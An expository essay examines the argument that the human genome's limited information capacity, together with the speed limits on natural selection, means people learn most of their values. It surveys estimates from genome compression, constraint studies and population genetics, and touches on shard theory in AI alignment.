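# Genome size, the speed of natural selection and the origin of human values

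## The argument from a small genome to learned values

The human genome, the full set of DNA a person inherits, can hold at most about 750 megabytes of information, a limit set by its length. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers argue that because the genome is so small, natural selection can have specified only a small part of what people want, and adults must have learned most of what they care about, starting from modest innate beginnings. Some of them also treat the way people acquire values as a guide to giving values to AI systems.

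The reasoning draws on genetics, evolutionary theory, neuroscience and machine learning, so a newcomer needs a little vocabulary from each.

### Base pairs, bits and bytes

A DNA molecule is a long chain of chemical units called base pairs. Each position holds one of four possibilities, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. The order of the letters matters because cells use some stretches as templates for proteins, while other stretches control when and where cells make those proteins.

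A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, such as the result of a fair coin toss. Picking one letter out of four takes two such choices, so a base pair can hold two bits, and four base pairs fill one eight-bit byte. The human genome is roughly three billion base pairs long, so its storage capacity, the most information that a DNA sequence of that length could hold, is about 750 megabytes. Figures for the genome's size differ partly because people count differently. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, puts it at 3 gigabytes, which is the space that three billion letters occupy in a text file at one byte each.

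A genome of random letters would have the same storage capacity as a working genome of the same length, so the argument also needs a measure of genetic information. This is how far selection has moved a population's DNA from what mutation and chance alone would produce. Suppose mutation and chance alone would make all four letters equally common at some position. If selection instead keeps a G there in everybody, the position holds two bits, because selection has picked one letter out of four. If G and A work equally well and only C and T cause harm, it holds one bit. If the letter doesn't affect survival or reproduction, it holds none.

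Some biologists dislike treating DNA as a stored message. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) rejects the common pictures of the genome as a blueprint or an algorithm. The choice of picture doesn't change the number of possible sequences, but it does affect what people think a genome with a given number of bits can build.

### Mutation, selection and chance

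Cells occasionally make errors, called mutations, when they copy DNA, so a child's genome contains some letters that neither parent inherited. Most mutations have little or no effect, some do damage, and a few help. Natural selection occurs when carriers of one version of a sequence leave more surviving offspring, on average, than carriers of another. For example, babies with a broken copy of a gene that helps the brain register an empty stomach may feed poorly and die young more often, so the broken copy becomes rare over the generations.

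Luck also changes a population's DNA. Each parent passes on a random half of their genome, and accidents kill carriers of good and bad versions of a gene alike, so a version can spread or vanish for reasons unrelated to its effects. Biologists call this "genetic drift". It is stronger in small populations, for the same reason that ten coin tosses are more likely than ten thousand to stray far from half heads. Drift can eliminate a version that helps only very slightly, or make a slightly harmful one universal.

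Of these processes, only selection systematically builds up information about what works. Mutation changes DNA letters, and random genetic change makes versions of a gene more or less common, regardless of whether the result is useful.

### Hunger and loyalty

A drive is an innate mechanism that makes some states rewarding or aversive. Hunger is a drive, and a newborn doesn't have to learn to find an empty stomach unpleasant. A value is something a person cares about and acts on, such as loyalty to a friend. Someone who keeps a friend's secret even when it puts them at a disadvantage is acting on that value. This definition leaves open whether the loyalty comes from a specific inherited mechanism, from experience, or from a mixture of the two, because that is the matter in dispute.

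Learning from reward links a small genome to learned values. A reward function is the rule that turns an animal's or AI system's situation into the signal it learns from, and hunger is part of the human reward function. Because hunger makes eating rewarding, a child who eats well at a grandmother's house may come to love one particular soup, then the kitchen, and eventually cooking for other people, without needing a gene for any of these.

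*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley, gives a similar account of friendship. Seeing a friend smile triggers a reward, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. This learning influences later decisions in favour of the friendship. On this account, evolution may have supplied the response to smiles, while the attachment to a particular friend grew from experience.

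### The six premises

Writers seldom set out the whole argument in one place. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. The human genome can hold at most a certain number of bits.
2. Natural selection could fill only some of that space with genetic information and preserve it.
3. Only part of that genetic information describes drives.
4. A description of human values needs more bits than that.
5. So people learn the rest.
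6. Training an AI system resembles this process closely enough for developers to draw lessons from it.

Premises 1 to 3 are successive subtractions that leave whatever is available for drives. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist formerly at Google DeepMind, gives a reason for the last subtraction in his interview with Patel. Genetically, people have a lot in common with yeast, he points out, because so much of the genome is needed just to make a cell that can recycle its waste, obtain energy and replicate. The genes that shape the brain must also provide for breathing, sight and movement.

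Let D be the number of bits that describe drives and V the number needed to describe an adult's values in full. If V is larger than D, at least V − D bits came from somewhere other than the inherited description of drives. According to Premise 5, that source is learning, but the subtraction does not establish this. Some of the bits might instead come from inherited information that shapes values without belonging to any drive, or from accidents of development in the womb.

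The argument depends mostly on the claim that V is larger than D. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose account of the brain influenced much of this literature, defended the claim in the comments on Geoffrey Miller's essay *The heritability of human values* (2022). Byrnes likes a certain brand of chocolate, a certain river and a certain neighbour, and says he could list 5,000 more such things. He clearly does not have a separate gene for each. Genes that affect taste probably help to explain his liking for the chocolate, and other genes may contribute to his enjoyment of the river, but a first kiss on its bank would have contributed too. He guesses that describing the inherited reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, and that describing everything an adult likes or desires would take millions or billions. Nobody has counted the lines, and lines of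 code do not convert neatly into bits.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, offered a seemingly firmer number in the same discussion. He wrote that the connections in the adult cortex and cerebellum have a capacity of around 10¹⁵ bits, compared with about 10⁹ for the genome, and called it "simply a physical fact" that most of the mind's complexity is learned. His larger figure covers everything those connections could store, including vocabulary, faces and routes, so it is not an estimate of V. To draw a conclusion about values from it, one must also assume that values take up a good deal of that space, or at least more of it than the genome could have specified.

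Loyalty to a friend shows why V is hard to determine. A description that includes the friend's face, voice and shared history is long, and no ancestor's genes could have contained it. "Favour people who have stood by you" is short, and applies to friends no ancestor met. Premise 4 depends heavily on which description counts as the value. Description length, the number of bits needed to specify something, also depends on the decoder, which is everything that turns a genome into an adult, from cell machinery to a normal childhood environment. The more the decoder supplies, the shorter the description can be.

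Premise 6 is separate from the others, because a person might agree that humans learn most of their values but deny that training an AI system is much like a childhood. Byrnes himself stresses that programmers can design an AI system's reward function however they like, whereas parents have no direct access to their children's reward centres.

### Three limits on the genome

The opening premises contain three limits that are easy to confuse. Premise 1 concerns how much information a genome can store, which depends only on the length of its sequence. Premise 2 concerns both how fast selection can add genetic information and how much it can maintain. The speed is limited because selection acts only through differences in reproductive success, and a human couple can have only so many children. The amount selection can maintain is limited because every generation brings new mutations, and if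 a genome contains too much information that mutation can damage, the damage builds up faster than selection removes it.

These limits do not always apply together. A species may carry a very long genome and keep only a small portion of it in working order. Hunger is ancient and shared with other mammals, so selection has had plenty of time to build its machinery, and the limit on selection's speed has little bearing on it. The maintenance limit still applies, because mutation damages old sequences as readily as new ones. The speed limit matters most for traits found only in humans, which have had only the few million years since the human line separated from that of chimpanzees to evolve. It therefore leaves less room for evolution to have specified loyalty between friends if that loyalty rests on capacities only humans have than if it rests on something many social mammals share.

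Evidence against one limit is not evidence against the others. Even if selection can add information to the genome much faster than biologists once thought, the genome's size still limits how much it can hold.

### Who uses the argument, and for what

Neuroscientists use the early part of this argument to think about how brains develop. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that specifying the wiring of the human cortex connection by connection might take at least 10¹⁵ bits, between a hundred thousand and a million times what the genome can hold. They call this mismatch a genomic bottleneck and infer that the genome holds rules for wiring rather than a list of connections. A rule as simple as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can lay out a grid of any size. Their interest, though, is in how such a short genome can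 still provide for innate abilities, such as spiders building webs soon after birth and monkeys fearing snakes. They see no crisp line in practice between innate and learned abilities, since innate abilities are a foundation for learned ones.

For AI researchers, the small genome is part of the puzzle of why people learn so much from so little. Some compare evolution to pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from huge quantities of text. Patel objects that the genome carries too little information for the comparison to work. He finds a possible answer in Marblestone's suggestion that evolution stored reward functions instead of knowledge. One reward function might take a single line of code, and a thousand such lines take up very little space. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company SSI, told Patel in another interview that evolution had supplied "a small amount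 of the most useful information possible". He thinks people probably inherit a lot for vision, hearing and locomotion. Mathematics and coding are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, so he takes people's ability to learn them as a sign that humans have a better method of learning.

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people intend, extend the argument to values. The best-known version in their field is shard theory, which according to Miller is mostly the work of Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley. "Shards" are influences on decisions that people learn through rewards, like the attachment to the smiling friend. Pope and Turner hold that human values grew out of "crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry". Their case rests on more than a count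 of bits. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner (2022) argues that genes could wire up a detector for a cute face but could not directly build one for the thought of helping a friend. Daniel Filan (2023), who interviewed Pope for a podcast on AI safety, describes shard theory as a perspective on alignment that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common, which is an application of premise 6. If a person's concern for others can arise from simple rewards and experience, the human case may show how an artificial system could acquire such concern without anyone specifying it in full.

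Proponents of this argument disagree about how much to attribute to the genome. Byrnes regards the inherited circuitry as intricate rather than "crude", though much less complex than the desires that people learn with its help.

Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks that evolution supplied far more than shard theory allows. He grants that the genome cannot specify every connection in the brain, but says that nobody claims it does, just as nobody claims that it fixes the position of every cell in the heart or liver. He thinks the shortage of bits shows little about what evolution supplied, because development can depend on regularities in the world that every child will meet, a point he credits to the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. He observes that lungs grow properly only in an atmosphere with the right gases, yet it would be odd to say that they learn their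 structure from the air. He also cites studies finding that many psychological traits have substantial heritability, meaning that a substantial share of the differences between people goes with differences in their genes. On this view, loyalty to a friend could be an evolved adaptation even though each child has to find out who the friend is.

The shard theorists answered that Miller had wrongly assumed they believed in a blank slate. They expected genes to account for roughly half of the variation in a given trait, including values, and their claim was about how genes exert that influence.

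## How many bits the genome stores and how many selection has shaped

"The information in the genome" can mean three quantities. Storage capacity, the subject of Premise 1, is about 750 megabytes (MB). Compressed length is the size of the smallest file that a computer could use to rebuild the sequence exactly. Compression programs have reduced the human genome to about 540 MB. Genetic information, the subject of Premise 2, is the information that selection has contributed. Nobody has measured it for the human genome, but comparisons between species give a rough idea.

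### Storage capacity

The figure of 750 MB, or six billion bits, comes from rounding the genome to three billion base pairs. In *The complete sequence of a human genome*, Nurk, Koren and colleagues filled in the last 8% of the human sequence and counted 3.055 billion base pairs without the Y chromosome, which comes to 764 MB. *Genome Compression Against a Reference* (Laud, Menghani and Keralapura, 2020) uses 3.1 billion, or 775 MB.

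Most human cells carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, so some writers double the figure to 1.5 gigabytes. That is correct as a measure of the DNA in a cell, but the two copies are nearly identical, so the second adds little information. Laud and colleagues put the difference between any two people's genomes at less than 1%. A program called DNAZip uses this similarity to store only the places where one person's sequence differs from an agreed reference sequence. The resulting list takes up about 4 MB, and Laud and colleagues shortened it by about another 11%.

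Szewczyk and Rahmann (2026), in *Hecate*, also stored two assembled human genomes as differences from the reference. Each was a single parental copy from a different person, and together they took up 35.6 MB, or about 18 MB each. The assemblies probably contain stretches that the older reference sequence lacks, which would explain much of the gap between 18 MB and 4 MB. On either figure, a second copy adds less than 3% to the storage needed for the first.

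The second copy of the genome adds even less to what evolution has specified. Both copies come from the same population and share its history of selection, so the second mostly repeats what selection built into the first.

### Compressed length

Compression works by prediction. A program reads the sequence letter by letter, assigns a probability to each possible next letter, and uses log₂(1/p) bits to record a letter it gave probability p. If it cannot predict at all, it gives each of the four letters a probability of one quarter and uses two bits per letter.

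JARVIS3 (Sousa, Pinho and Pratas, 2024) is a compression program that combines several ways of predicting the next letter of a DNA sequence. One of them finds an earlier occurrence of the last dozen or so letters and predicts that the letter that followed them there will come next. After h correct predictions and m wrong ones, it gives the predicted letter a probability of (h + 1)/(h + m + 2). After eighteen correct predictions and no wrong ones, that probability is 19/20, and encoding a nineteenth correct prediction takes only 0.07 bits. If the prediction is wrong, the other three letters share the remaining 1/20 equally, and encoding the actual letter takes about 5.9 bits. Long repeats therefore compress very well. The human genome has many of them, largely because pieces of DNA called transposable elements have copied themselves around it.

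Sousa and colleagues compressed the complete human genome to about 539 MB, or roughly 1.4 bits per letter, the best result in a public benchmark in December 2024. *DNA Compression with Genomic Language Models* reports 1.47 bits per letter from a small language model trained on the DNA of several species, which ranked fourth in that benchmark. Szewczyk and Rahmann built much faster programs that need 1.56 to 1.60 bits, and excluded from their comparison everyday tools such as gzip that could not get below two bits.

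Several different methods give between 1.4 and 1.6 bits per letter. A shorter description could still exist. All of these programs would fail to detect the pattern in the digits of π, for example, though a few lines of code can generate them. But a genome has accumulated random mutations for hundreds of millions of years, and no short rule generates random letters, so there is little reason to expect a drastically smaller file.

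Compression lowers the ceiling in Premise 1 by a little under a third, but it is a poor guide to Premise 2. A random string of A, C, G and T cannot be compressed, yet it does nothing for the animal carrying it. Some of the most important sequence also compresses badly. "Protein is incompressible", a 1999 paper by Nevill-Manning and Witten cited by Szewczyk and Rahmann, showed that reading further back along a protein chain soon stops helping to predict its next unit. A compressed file's size depends on how regular the sequence is, and selection can favour irregular sequences as easily as regular ones.

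### Genetic information

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, give genetic information an exact formula. Imagine evolution running many times over from the same starting conditions, first with mutation and drift alone and then with selection as well. Call the probability of ending up with outcome u in the runs without selection φ(u), and its probability in the runs with selection ψ(u). The genetic information is then

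D = Σ ψ(u) log₂( ψ(u) / φ(u) )

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The logarithm measures how much more or less likely selection has made an outcome, in doublings or halvings, and the ψ(u) in front weights each outcome by how often it occurs. If selection makes no difference, ψ equals φ everywhere and D is zero. Statisticians know this quantity as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Suppose that mutation and drift alone would leave each of the four letters at a site 25% of the time. If selection holds one letter at 97% and the others at 1% each, the favoured letter contributes 0.97 × log₂(0.97/0.25), or 1.90 bits. The other three together contribute 0.03 × log₂(0.01/0.25), or −0.14 bits, so the site holds about 1.76 bits.

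If selection raises the favoured letter only to 40% and leaves the others at 20% each, the two parts of the sum are 0.27 and −0.19, so the site holds about 0.08 bits, less than a twentieth as much. As selection gets stronger, the information rises slowly at first and then faster. A site with its favoured letter at 80% still holds slightly under one bit.

These percentages describe the imagined reruns, and they can differ greatly from what a geneticist would find in people alive today. A letter that everyone now shares may have spread by luck, and in other runs a different letter would have spread instead. If selection favours none of the letters over the others, the site holds no genetic information, even if everyone alive today has the same letter there.

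Hledík and colleagues apply the same formula to observable traits, or phenotypes, and prove that the information in a phenotype can never exceed the information in the DNA. Suppose one random control sequence in eight happened to give a gene a suitable level of activity. Selection that kept the activity at that level would then account for three bits. Laboratories have begun to measure the activity that random control sequences produce in yeast and in the bacterium *E. coli*, which is the first part of this calculation, but nobody can do the same for hunger. The limit still applies to hunger, so the bits that selection has put into drives cannot exceed the bits it has put into the genome.

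### What comparing species reveals

Nobody can rerun human evolution, but related species are a partial substitute, since they have evolved separately from a common starting point. Where a sequence matters, selection removes most of the mutations that damage it, and the species go on resembling one another there long after the rest of their DNA has drifted apart. Geneticists call such sequence constrained. The constrained share of the genome is the usual estimate of the functional fraction, the share whose sequence affects fitness. (Other estimates start from the harm that mutation does.)

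Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, studied insertions and deletions, mutations that add or remove DNA letters. They lined up the genomes of two species and measured the unbroken stretches between these mutations. If the mutations fell at random and selection had no effect on them, the number of stretches would fall at a predictable rate as length increased. Real genomes contain far more long stretches than this predicts. Rands and colleagues attributed the surplus to selection and added up its length, trimming each stretch because some DNA on either side of a functional sequence is free of these mutations by chance.

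Rands and colleagues got different answers depending on which species they compared. Humans and horses share about 111 million base pairs of constrained sequence, while humans and mice share only 69 million, or 2.2% of the human genome. More distant relatives share less because lineages lose functional sequences and gain others. This turnover has a half-life of more than a billion years for sequence that codes for proteins, but about half of the other constrained sequence has been gained or lost in the last 130 million years. Rands and colleagues fitted a decay curve to each type of sequence and extrapolated it to zero distance, which corresponds to comparing the human genome with itself. This gave 253 million base pairs, or 8.2% of the genome, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2%.

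The margin leaves out some sources of error, including the extrapolation's assumptions that the total amount of functional sequence stays constant over time and that all sequence of a given type turns over at the same rate. The authors say they may have overestimated the turnover, in which case 8.2% is too high. If every constrained base pair held two bits, the constrained 8.2% of the genome's 750 MB would hold about 61 MB.

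A larger comparison, *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals* (Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues, 2023), aligned the genomes of 240 species and scored each human base pair by how much less it had changed than expected by chance. It then compared scores across the whole genome with scores in the remains of ancient transposable elements, used as a sample of DNA not under selection. The surplus of high scores implied that at least 332 million base pairs, or 10.7% of the genome, are constrained by selection. At two bits each, that is about 80 MB. Earlier studies using similar methods on far fewer mammals had found a minimum of 5%. Part of the increase comes from greater statistical power, because comparing more species makes it possible to detect weaker constraint.

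Estimating how much of the genome is constrained is easier than identifying which base pairs are. Christmas and colleagues could identify only 101 million constrained base pairs, 3.26% of the genome, while keeping the expected share of false positives to 5%. When they raised that limit to 20%, the figure rose to 7.56%.

Ponting, who helped produce the 8.2% estimate, reviewed this work in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (2023). He gives the 332 million base pairs as 11.6% of the genome because he divides by a length of 2.85 billion. He also points out that the method ignored known differences in mutation rate between regions about ten million base pairs long. That could matter, since a region where mutations are rare would look much like one where selection removes them.

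Comparisons across mammals also tend to miss functional sequence that arose recently, which is a drawback for studying traits found only in humans. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* partly addresses this by identifying stretches that help to control genes and are constrained only among primates. Data from 141,456 people suggest that these stretches still matter, because the genes they appear to control carry fewer disabling mutations than expected by chance and the stretches themselves show signs of continuing selection.

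### Why constrained DNA holds less than two bits per base pair

The 61 MB and 80 MB figures assume that selection allows only one letter at every constrained position, but it often allows more. Cells read protein-coding DNA in groups of three letters, and each group stands for one of the twenty amino acids that make up proteins, or for "stop". There are 64 possible groups, so most amino acids have more than one. Only ATG stands for methionine, so a position in a protein that requires methionine uses all six bits of capacity in its three letters. Glutamate can be written as GAA or GAG, so a position that requires it uses five bits. Glycine can be written as GG followed by any letter, so a position that requires it uses four.

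Christmas and colleagues found this pattern across mammals. Where any change of letter changes the amino acid, 74.1% of base pairs were constrained, compared with 18.5% where all four letters give the same amino acid. Some of the constrained base pairs in the second group presumably have another function, such as marking where the cell should cut and rejoin its copy of the gene. The method of Rands and colleagues would tend to count even interchangeable letters as constrained, because deleting one shifts the reading of every group of letters that follows. By their measure, between 80% and 88% of annotated protein-coding sequence in humans and mice is constrained.

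Control sequences leave even more freedom. Many genes switch on when a protein attaches to a short pattern of letters nearby. Holding a six-letter pattern at one exact spot would take twelve bits. If the pattern works anywhere within a region of 1,000 letters, selection has to supply only slightly more than two bits, because a random region of that length contains any given six-letter pattern a little over a fifth of the time. A comparison of two closely related species would still find six constrained letters, because the pattern would usually sit in the same place in both. The freedom shows up only over longer periods. Rands and colleagues cite cases in which the same gene-controlling protein attaches at different places near the same gene in different species, apparently to the same effect.

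So 61 MB overstates the genetic information in the DNA that Rands and colleagues counted, and 80 MB likewise overstates it for the later estimate. The size of each overestimate is unknown.

### Information spread over many weak sites

Species comparisons can also undercount the bits that selection has shaped. A site where selection raises one letter from 25% to 40% changes between species almost as freely as a site not under selection, so these comparisons will usually classify it as unconstrained. Each such site holds only 0.08 bits, but a genome has room for a great many of them.

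Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 individuals evolving for about 200,000 generations. Each individual had 1,000 sites, and each site came in two versions, one of which raised fitness by 1%. Without selection, an individual would carry the better version at around 500 sites, and seldom at fewer than 450 or more than 550. Selection was too weak to determine the version at any single site, but the better one appeared roughly two-thirds of the time instead of half, which amounts to 0.088 bits per site. Across all 1,000 sites that adds up to 88 bits, as much as 44 sites where selection allows only one letter out of four. A typical individual carried the better version at around 670 sites, far more than chance would produce.

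This matters because studies that search whole genomes for the sources of differences between people have found that many traits depend on large numbers of sites with tiny effects. Suppose, for illustration, that selection kept the favoured letter at 40% at every base pair outside the constrained 8.2%. Those 2.75 billion base pairs would hold about 27 MB, nearly half as much as the maximum for the constrained part. If only a tenth of them were under such selection, they would hold less than 3 MB. No one knows which is closer to the truth, and Hledík and colleagues caution that their theory needs further development before it can give a figure for any actual species.

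Premise 2 therefore has no agreed number. As an estimate of the information that selection has put into the human genome, 61 MB probably overcounts the constrained part and omits the rest. It could be too high or too low, though no estimate of constraint so far comes near the genome's storage capacity.

### The dispute over "functional"

Much larger estimates of the functional fraction also appear in print, most often the 80% from ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, a consortium that maps biochemical activity along the human genome. According to Rands and colleagues, about 80% of the genome counts as functional if activity in any one of ENCODE's tests is enough. They object that the result then depends on which tests researchers choose and where they set the cut-offs, and they doubt that a stretch of DNA has a function merely because cells copy it into RNA. Ponting sides with W. Ford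 Doolittle and colleagues, who would call a site functional only if selection acts on its variants. He notes that the 240-species project examined 15.6 million places where gene-controlling proteins attach to DNA, and 88% of them showed no conservation. In ENCODE's maps, protein-coding sequence and the short patches that proteins touch together make up 9% of the genome, close to the 8.2% that Rands and colleagues estimated by a different method. Hledík and colleagues suggest debating how much information the genome contains rather than what fraction of it is functional. A protein may attach to a stretch of DNA that would work just as well with most of its letters changed, and such a stretch can be active in every cell of the body while holding almost no bits.

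## How fast natural selection can add information

J. B. S. Haldane was the first to calculate how far a species' limited number of offspring slows natural selection, in *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957). He began with a cattle breeder who wants to improve several qualities at once. Perhaps only one cow in a hundred has them all, but cattle breed so slowly that the breeder can't cull even half of the females. Wild animals and people face the same constraint, and Haldane thought the resulting cost of selection was "perhaps the main" factor determining the speed of evolution, as quoted in a review essay in Inference.

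### Haldane's cost of selection

Consider a gene variant that lets adults digest milk, in a population of N people. For simplicity, suppose each person has only one copy of every gene. A fraction p of the people carry the variant. The rest have an additional risk s of dying before they have children.

In each generation, selection therefore causes about s(1 − p)N extra deaths among people without the variant. Haldane called these selective deaths. *Substitution load revisited* (2025) explains that they include children who are never born, because lower fertility has the same mathematical effect as higher mortality. The variant's share of the population rises by about s·p(1 − p) per generation. Dividing the deaths by the rise gives N/p deaths for each unit of increase in p, which doesn't depend on s. Stronger selection causes more deaths per generation but over fewer generations, so the total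 is the same.

Adding up the deaths from the variant's starting frequency until everyone carries it gives N × ln(1/p), where p is now the starting frequency. If one person in 10,000 carries the variant at the start, the total is 9.2 times the population. Humans and cattle have two copies of each gene, which usually raises the total. The size of the increase depends on whether one copy of the variant is enough for the benefit. Haldane took 30 times the population as a typical value.

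He then assumed that selective deaths come to about a tenth of the population in each generation. At that rate, it takes 300 generations to accumulate the selective deaths needed for one substitution, the replacement of one variant by another throughout a population. This agreed with the slow pace of change that biologists saw in the fossil record.

The limit depends on the assumption that a tenth of the population dies selectively in each generation. *Substitution load revisited* argues that a high proportion of deaths can be selective. If half of the population died selectively in each generation, a substitution would need only 60 generations. Nunney (2003), in *The Cost of Natural Selection Revisited*, tested the limit by simulating a population in a constantly changing environment, with one to seven traits that affected survival, each controlled by a single gene. He varied the number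 of offspring per individual, the size of the population and the mutation rate. The number of new beneficial mutations per generation had the greatest influence on the outcome, more than the number of offspring.

### From deaths to bits

Motoo Kimura, a Japanese geneticist, converted Haldane's number of deaths into an amount of information. *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) defines the information in a genetic change as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would have happened by chance.

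Without selection, each copy of a gene is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later copies, so a variant that makes up a fraction p of the copies has a probability p of taking over. Selection that makes its success certain adds log₂(1/p) bits. By Haldane's calculation, this requires selective deaths totalling ln(1/p) times the population size. A variant that starts at a frequency of 1/1024 therefore adds 10 bits and requires deaths equal to 6.9 times the population size, while one that starts at one in a million adds about 20 bits and requires 13.8 times. The ratio is always 1.44 bits for each population-sized batch of selective deaths, because log₂(x) is 1.44 times ln(x).

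So the rate of gain is 1.44 times the fitness that the population loses per generation through substitutions, which Kimura called the substitutional load. *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (Kimura, 1960) derives a value for this load from a hypothesis that Kimura called the principle of minimum genetic load. He supposed that evolution adjusts the mutation rate, and the degree to which a single copy of a harmful mutation has an effect, to minimize the total fitness lost through harmful mutations and substitutions. Using Haldane's rate of one substitution per 300 generations and an estimate of the damage that mutations do, Kimura calculated a load of 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation.

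The figure of 0.29 bits per generation is less precise than it looks, because it depends on an unproven principle and on Haldane's guess about selective deaths. It is also an upper limit, the most information that selection could add with a load of 0.199. At Haldane's rate of one substitution every 300 generations, it would mean 86 bits per substitution. A variant that starts at a frequency of one in a million gains only 20 bits by becoming fixed, so substitution at Haldane's rate would not reach the limit.

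Kimura estimated that animals had accumulated about 10⁸ bits, or about 12 MB, since the start of the Cambrian period, which he put at 500 million years ago. This matches his rate if a generation lasts about a year. He thought this information must represent the improved organisation of higher animals over their ancestors at that time. Those 12 MB are about a fifth of the 61 MB that the constrained part of the human genome could hold at two bits per letter, though some of that sequence is much older than the Cambrian.

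Kimura assigns ten bits to a single substitution, although a DNA letter can hold only two. His figure reflects how unlikely it is that a variant that is rare today would spread by chance. Over hundreds of millions of generations, however, mutation would produce every letter at that position many times, and chance alone would leave the favoured one there about a quarter of the time. Measured against that baseline, the position holds two bits. Kimura's count suits questions about how much selection was needed, but the two-bit count is the right one for how much a genome can specify.

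### Worden's limit and the human brain

Robert Worden, a researcher at University College London, published another speed limit in 1995. He counted information in observable traits instead of DNA. If half of one species has blue eyes and half has brown, while all of another species has blue, the second species has one more bit. A species also gains a bit if the typical spread of its members' weights narrows from 10 kg to 5 kg either side of the average.

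*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden 2022), a postscript to that paper, puts the limit at about log₂(B/2) bits per generation over the long run, where B is the average number of offspring per pair. A stable population keeps two offspring from each pair, so selection can at best pick out the fittest 2/B of all offspring. Four offspring per pair allow one bit and eight allow two. Those bits must cover every improvement in the species, from its immune system to its behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used a similar limit of one bit per generation for mammals in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007).

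Worden applied his limit to brains. Animals with brains have existed for more than 500 million years, or about 100 million generations by his estimate. If selection added a tenth of a bit of brain design per generation, no animal's brain could contain more than about 10 million bits of design, or 1.25 MB. The rapid enlargement of the human brain took only about two million years, less than 1% of the time that brains have existed. He concluded that people share about 99% of their brain design with other primates, and that the human brain mostly has more of the same circuits rather than different ones.

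He mistakenly equates two million years with 10,000 generations, which would make each generation 200 years long. At 25 years per generation, the period contains 80,000 generations. At a tenth of a bit each, they would add 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, of new design. That is less than a thousandth of his 10 million bits, so correcting the error doesn't weaken his conclusion.

Worden used this to argue against a 2014 proposal by Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and colleagues that the key ability behind grammar appeared in a single, rapid event within the last 200,000 years. He objected that if the ability needed 24 bits of brain design, the chance of one random event producing it in any of the roughly 10,000 (2¹³) people breeding at the time was about 2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴, or one in 2,000. He thinks language developed gradually and mostly reused abilities that primates already had. If loyalty between friends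 depends on machinery found only in humans, the same reasoning would imply that this machinery is a small modification of something older.

The limit itself is less secure. Worden admits that his mathematics was not rigorous. He illustrates the limit with a fish that evolves a sense of electric fields, which needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. Chance won't produce 40 correct bits at once, so he splits the sense into ten improvements of four bits, each worth 2%. About one fish in sixteen would have the first improvement by luck, and that improvement would take roughly 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten improvements would take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. This assumes that the improvements spread one after another. If they help independently, several can spread at once, and sexual reproduction makes this much easier.

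### What recombination changes

When an animal makes eggs or sperm, its cells shuffle the DNA it received from its two parents, a process called recombination. Suppose one family has a new variant that improves night vision and another has one that improves digestion. In an asexual species, the descendants of the two families compete, and one of the variants will disappear unless it arises again among the winners. In a sexual species, a descendant of both families can inherit both variants. Recombination also separates a useful variant from harmful ones nearby on the same chromosome, so the useful one can spread without them.

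In a 1999 paper, the Cambridge physicist David MacKay built a simple model of how fast natural selection can add information, which he repeated in chapter 19 of his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). As Worden describes the model, each individual's genome is a row of G sites, each in a good or a bad state, and the individual's fitness is the number of good sites. In every generation the population doubles, and then the less fit half dies.

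Suppose G is one million and each site starts in a random state. The average individual has 500,000 good sites, and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is 500. In a bell curve, the fitter half averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the whole, so the survivors have on average 400 more good sites than their whole generation. Recombination then reshuffles their sites and restores most of the variation that selection used up, so the next round of selection can add nearly as many. The gain is proportional to the square root of G because the standard deviation is. In a model with mutation but no recombination, MacKay found a gain of only about one bit per generation.

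MacKay counts every extra good site as a bit, but measuring genetic information gives a different figure at the start. Four hundred extra good sites among a million raise the share of good sites from 50% to 50.04%, which is only half a bit in total. The information at a site grows roughly with the square of the shift from 50%, so later generations add far more. After a hundred generations the share is about 53%, which is some 2,600 bits, whereas a steady one bit per generation would give 100. The population reaches a million bits after about 2,500 generations, an average of 400 per generation. MacKay's square root therefore describes the average rate over the whole process, but not the rate at the beginning.

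The model makes several assumptions that make selection faster. It assumes that every site already varies in the population and that the better version is already common. It also assumes that selection always favours the same versions and ranks individuals perfectly, with no healthy animals dying through bad luck. In reality, most of the human genome doesn't vary between people at any one time, and an animal's death usually depends more on its surroundings than on how many good sites it has.

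Worden criticizes MacKay's assumption that fitness is a sum. A protein works only if it folds correctly, and its fold depends on how the parts of the chain interact. A series of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any step fails. Worden therefore argues that fitness resembles a product, which is zero if any factor is zero, and that MacKay's result is irrelevant to any living species.

This goes too far, because a product of many factors that each vary by a percent or so behaves almost exactly like a sum, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Worden also finds it incredible that many different genomes would have the same fitness, as MacKay's model implies, but two people can easily be the same height with different sets of height-related variants. The important assumption is that a variant helpful to one individual will also help others, whatever the rest of their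 genomes contain.

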